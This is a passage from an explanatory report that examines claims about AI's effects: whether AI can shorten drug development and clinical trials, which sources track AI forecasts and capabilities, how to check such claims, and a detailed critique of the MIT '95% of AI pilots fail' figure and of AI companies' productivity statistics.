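| Find a target and choose a molecule | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 14.5 | 12 | 10.5 | 2.5 |

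The speed-up AI has already shown in discovery shortens the whole path by 17%, and instant discovery would shorten it by 28%. Any larger saving has to come from trials and review. The table leaves out animal safety tests before phase 1, so even the total in the last column is slightly too low.

Few drugs complete clinical development in close to 2.5 years. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found that drugs for rare diseases typically took 7.2 years from the first trial to the application for approval, though one of them, adagrasib, took 2.9 years. For infectious diseases, *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* found a median clinical development time of 7.3 years. The shortest was eight months, for two COVID-19 vaccines.

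At the average pace in these figures, a drug that enters phase 3 in January 2027 would be approved in mid-2031, and one that enters phase 1 then would be approved in mid-2037. A new cure promised for 2030 is therefore realistic only if the drug is already in late trials or can get through trials much faster than usual.

The same test applies to Amodei's claim. If trials and review still took 10.5 years, a molecule designed on the first day of his ten-year period would reach patients after the period ended. If they took 3.4 years, which is adagrasib's time plus a six-month review, AI would have 6.6 years to find the cures, or 1.6 years in the five-year version of the claim. Amodei expects a drug that works very well to take about one year from start to finish, and his schedule depends on something close to that.

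Over a longer period, AI could save much more time, because most of the wait for a drug based on a new technology comes before clinical trials begin. *Timelines of translational science* found a median of 36 years from the start of a new technology to the first approved drug based on it, including 29 years before the first clinical trial. If AI made that early research ten times as fast and trials still took eight years, the wait would fall to about 11 years.

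### Could AI make trials faster?

Amodei's main reply is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. When a drug has a large effect, a much smaller trial can detect it. A common rule of thumb is:

patients needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the drug's effect divided by the usual spread between patients (the standard deviation). A trial requires 400 patients in each group if d is 0.2, and 100 if d is 0.4.

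Trials could finish much sooner if they needed fewer patients. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial treats each patient for one year but should take about three years in all, and recruitment probably accounts for much of the difference. If recruitment takes two years, a trial that needed only a quarter as many patients could recruit them in six months at the same rate and finish in about a year and a half. AI can't shorten the year of treatment unless doctors can rely on an earlier sign that the drug works.

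Small trials are also worse at finding rare side effects. If none of 300 patients has a particular serious reaction, it could still affect up to about 1 person in 100. With 3,000 patients, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. People with a fatal lung disease may accept the larger risk, but people with a skin disease have less reason to.

Better candidates would also help because most drugs fail. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) found that only 6.7% of drugs entering phase 1 reach approval. The FDA roughly estimates that 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2 and 25–30% of those pass phase 3, so about 6% pass all three. Raising the phase 1 rate to 90% would lift the overall rate only to about 8%, while doubling the phase 2 rate would lift it to about 13%. So far, AI drugs have shown an advantage only in phase 1.

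Companies can also test many candidates at once. If each has a 6.7% chance of approval, 15 independent candidates have a 65% chance of producing at least one approved drug. But candidates for the same disease often rely on the same theory of its cause, so they may all fail together. Running trials side by side also does not shorten any single trial.

Amodei also hopes that AI will produce better animal and cell models, or simulations that predict how people will respond. Researchers could use these to drop weak drug candidates before phase 2. But before regulators accept simulations in place of trials, someone has to show that the simulations predict the results of real trials, including trials of drugs that work in new ways. Showing this takes at least one round of trials at ordinary speed.

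Regulators can already move faster when they choose to. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval complete their trials about three years sooner. Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. High infection rates also helped, because they let trials show within months whether a vaccine worked. Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, so a trial of a drug to prevent it can't finish that quickly, even if the regulator is willing to move fast.

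## Where to find the evidence and how to check a claim

Figures about AI go out of date within months, so the table lists sources that regularly publish new ones. Three of them have not appeared earlier in this report. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations with the company's Claude models by type of work. The Stanford AI Index compiles statistics about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a research review that independent experts write for governments.

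| Source | What it covers | How often, and latest | Who pays | Open data | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *When AGI may come* | | | | | |
| ESPAI | AI researchers' dates for HLMI, FAOL and narrower milestones | Four times since 2016; latest 2024 | Donors | Yes, for 2023 | Slow to publish; dates depend on wording |
| LEAP | Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public | About every six weeks; wave 9, 2026 | Open Philanthropy | Questions and forecasts are online | Some questions ask what the panel itself will say |
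| Metaculus | Forecasts by anyone who joins the site | Continuous | Grants and paid projects | Mostly | Each AGI question has its own test for AGI |
| AI Futures Project | Its members' dates for AC, SAR and TED-AI | Every few months; November 2026 | Donors | Anyone can run the model online | Relies on a few people's judgement |
| *What AI can do* | | | | | |
| METR | Time horizons, uplift and AI's role in research | With major new models; November 2026 | Donors; AI companies supply access | Results yes, many tasks no | Too few long tasks |
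| Epoch AI | Benchmark scores, computing power and spending | Continuous; November 2026 | Donors and clients, including AI companies | Mostly | Benchmarks are tidier than real work |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects that AI completes alone | With major new models; November 2026 | Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI | Ten sample projects | Leaves out work that involves talking to a client |
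| *Use and gains* | | | | | |
| Census Bureau business survey | Share of American firms using AI | Every two weeks; autumn 2026 | Taxpayers | Yes, as totals | Counts firms, not hours of use |
| Labour productivity releases | Output per hour in the US | Quarterly; November 2026 | Taxpayers | Yes | Can't separate AI from other causes |
| NBER papers | Economists' studies of firms and workers | Every week | Grants and members | Varies by paper | Data are often a year old |
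| Anthropic Economic Index | What people use Claude for | Several times a year since February 2025 | Anthropic | Yes | Shows use of one company's models, not gains |
| Yale Budget Lab | Changes in the mix of occupations | Occasional updates since October 2025 | Donors | Yes | Misses large changes in small groups |
| *Overviews* | | | | | |
| Stanford AI Index | Research, investment, use and policy | Yearly, usually in spring | Stanford and sponsors, some of them AI companies | Yes | Mostly repeats other people's figures |
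| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Research on AI's abilities and risks | Yearly; February 2026 | UK government | Has none of its own | Months behind the field |

Funding matters most when the funder gains from a particular answer. AI Impacts argues that it has little reason to please donors with its survey, because money for such work has been easy to find. It also spent about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias, which would make little sense if it wanted a biased result. That makes deliberate bias unlikely, although donors may still prefer to support people who share their outlook. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists a grant for LEAP of $1,071,000 over two years, made as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI. METR depends on AI companies in that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it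 access to models and free use of them, which they could withdraw.

It also helps to know who is on a panel. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, so AI scientists are not a majority of LEAP's experts. The mix seems to make little difference. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared these groups, 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

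LEAP's forecasts are most useful when readers can check them against another source. In 2025 the median expert predicted that American workers would use generative AI in 18% of their working hours in 2030, up from 4.1%. The latest figure is 6.3%. If the share keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach about 17% by mid-2030, so this forecast is roughly on course.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were biased. A site's overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence for its AGI date, especially since most resolved questions concern much nearer and more familiar events.

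Overviews are a good place to start, but they can miss later evidence. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* called the evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research "mixed". It cited a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. METR published its assessment of Anthropic nine months later, so a reader who relied on the overview would have missed it. A source's description of itself can also be wrong. The AI Impacts website calls the 2024 survey, with 1,580 respondents, the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 2,778.

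### Six steps for checking a claim

1. **Find the exact claim and its definitions.** Go to the original and look for later corrections. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* seven months after publication to clarify what its date meant.
2. **Date the data and the model.** The publication date can be a year or more after the survey or trial, and the people in it may have used models that were already old.
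3. **Ask whether the gain was projected, reported by users or measured.** A projection depends on assumptions about adoption, and users often misjudge how much time they save.
4. **Find the comparison group.** Without one, we can't tell what would have happened without AI. A group of people who chose to use AI may have been more productive to begin with.
5. **Place the result on the chain from ability to benefit.** Evidence that AI can do a task, or that people use it, doesn't establish that firms produce more or that lives improve.
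6. **Look for a later result.** METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down dates from early 2025, and its follow-up later that year pointed towards a speed-up, though not conclusively.

### The "95%" of company AI pilots

In August 2025, the Fortune story *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) spread the claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Technology shares fell soon afterwards. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) explains that traders treated the finding as an indictment of AI as a whole, which was not what the research had found. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Aditya Challapally and three co-authors for NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops infrastructure for AI agents.

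The 95% failure figure covers only AI tools that a company builds or buys for a particular task, not general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of every 100 organisations in the sample, 60 had investigated a task-specific tool, 20 had piloted one, and 5 had put one into use with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The other 95 include 80 that never ran a pilot. As Wiblin (2026) pointed out on a podcast, 5 of the 20 that ran a pilot succeeded, or 25%. In *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*, Goedecke (2025) divided the 5 successes by the 60 organisations that had investigated a tool and got 8%, but noted that a company that looked into a tool and decided against it hasn't had a failed project.

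*The GenAI Divide* also defines success in two ways. In the main text, it means that users or executives reported a marked and sustained effect. In the appendix, it means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable indicators, and the researchers looked at returns six months after the pilot. A tool that only broke even would fail the first definition but could meet the second. We therefore can't tell how many of the successes and failures were based on measurements rather than impressions.

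The same document gives another pair of figures, 67% and 33%, that can be read in two ways. BigDATAwire, a trade publication that criticised the report for barely explaining its 95% failure rate, repeats the finding that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. On that reading, at least a third of these projects got past the pilot stage, which is hard to reconcile with a 95% failure rate. However, the report's own table labels the two figures as percentages of deployments, in which case they would show who built the deployed tools, not how often projects failed.

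The sample was small. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. Wiblin notes that Fortune gave much larger numbers, 150 interviews and 350 survey responses. The 5% seems to come from the interviews alone. If it is a share of all 52 organisations, it represents about three of them, and the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 16% because of chance. The success rate among pilots is even less certain. If three out of ten succeeded, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%. Wiblin calculates the 25% correctly, but the sample is too small to support that figure either.

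The report came out in July 2025 and measured returns six months after each pilot, so even the latest of those pilots must have ended by about January 2025. Companies were using the models of 2024, before coding agents became common. A tool that took a year to pay for itself would also have looked like a loss after six months.

There was no comparison group. Goedecke suggests ordinary IT projects as a comparison, and cites a 2015 survey in which 61% of them failed, including 98% of the large, complex ones. That makes a high failure rate for AI less surprising, but the comparison is loose because the two measure success differently. The IT survey counted a project as successful if it finished in reasonable time, stayed within budget and satisfied its users, which a project can do without raising profit.

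Wiblin found that the report's four authors were all developing or selling AI agent technology. The report recommends this technology as the remedy for failing AI projects and names NANDA as an example of it. This conflict of interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but readers who saw only the MIT name wouldn't have known about it.

Wiblin's correction needs checking too. According to the written summary of the episode, over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies regularly used tools like ChatGPT. The transcript has the correct version, which is that staff at over 90% of the companies did. A company with a thousand employees could count towards that 90% even if only a handful of them used AI. The finding is also about use, which comes before the effect on profit that the 95% was supposed to measure.

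Larger surveys give a better idea of what companies have gained. S&P Global (2025) found that 60% of respondents' organisations had implemented generative AI, but that also measures use. The best comparison for results is the survey of executives by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, in which 89% saw no effect on sales per employee. Like the 95%, that figure includes firms that don't use AI. Even if all of the 11% who reported an effect were among the 69% of firms that use it, only about 16% of users would have seen one. McKinsey's 2026 survey of mostly larger companies is more favourable, with 37% attributing at least some profit to AI.

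It is therefore fair to say that most companies using AI had not noticed a large effect on their results by early 2026. *The GenAI Divide* doesn't show that 95% of AI pilots fail, and it provides little evidence about today's models.

### A claim from a company that sells AI

In October 2026 Sacher and colleagues reported that 59% of staff at Anthropic say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. These are people's own estimates of the time saved on a task, so they don't show that AI makes most of Anthropic's staff four times as productive.

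The survey asked about tasks that AI is well suited to. If those take up 30% of someone's week, doing them in a quarter of the time makes the whole week's work only 1.29 times as fast (1 / (0.7 + 0.3/4)). The data are recent, but users reported the gain and nobody measured it. The comparison group is people in other jobs who also use AI, so the survey can show that Anthropic's staff report larger savings than others, but not how much they would get done without AI. On the chain from ability to benefit, the result concerns time saved on certain tasks. METR's assessment the following month is better evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

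Other impressive figures from AI companies measure the use of AI rather than any gain from it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged, and reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. Anthropic's figure is a share of code, which could reach 100% without the company producing anything more. OpenAI's figure measures the agents' work, so it would be just as high if researchers discarded half of the results.
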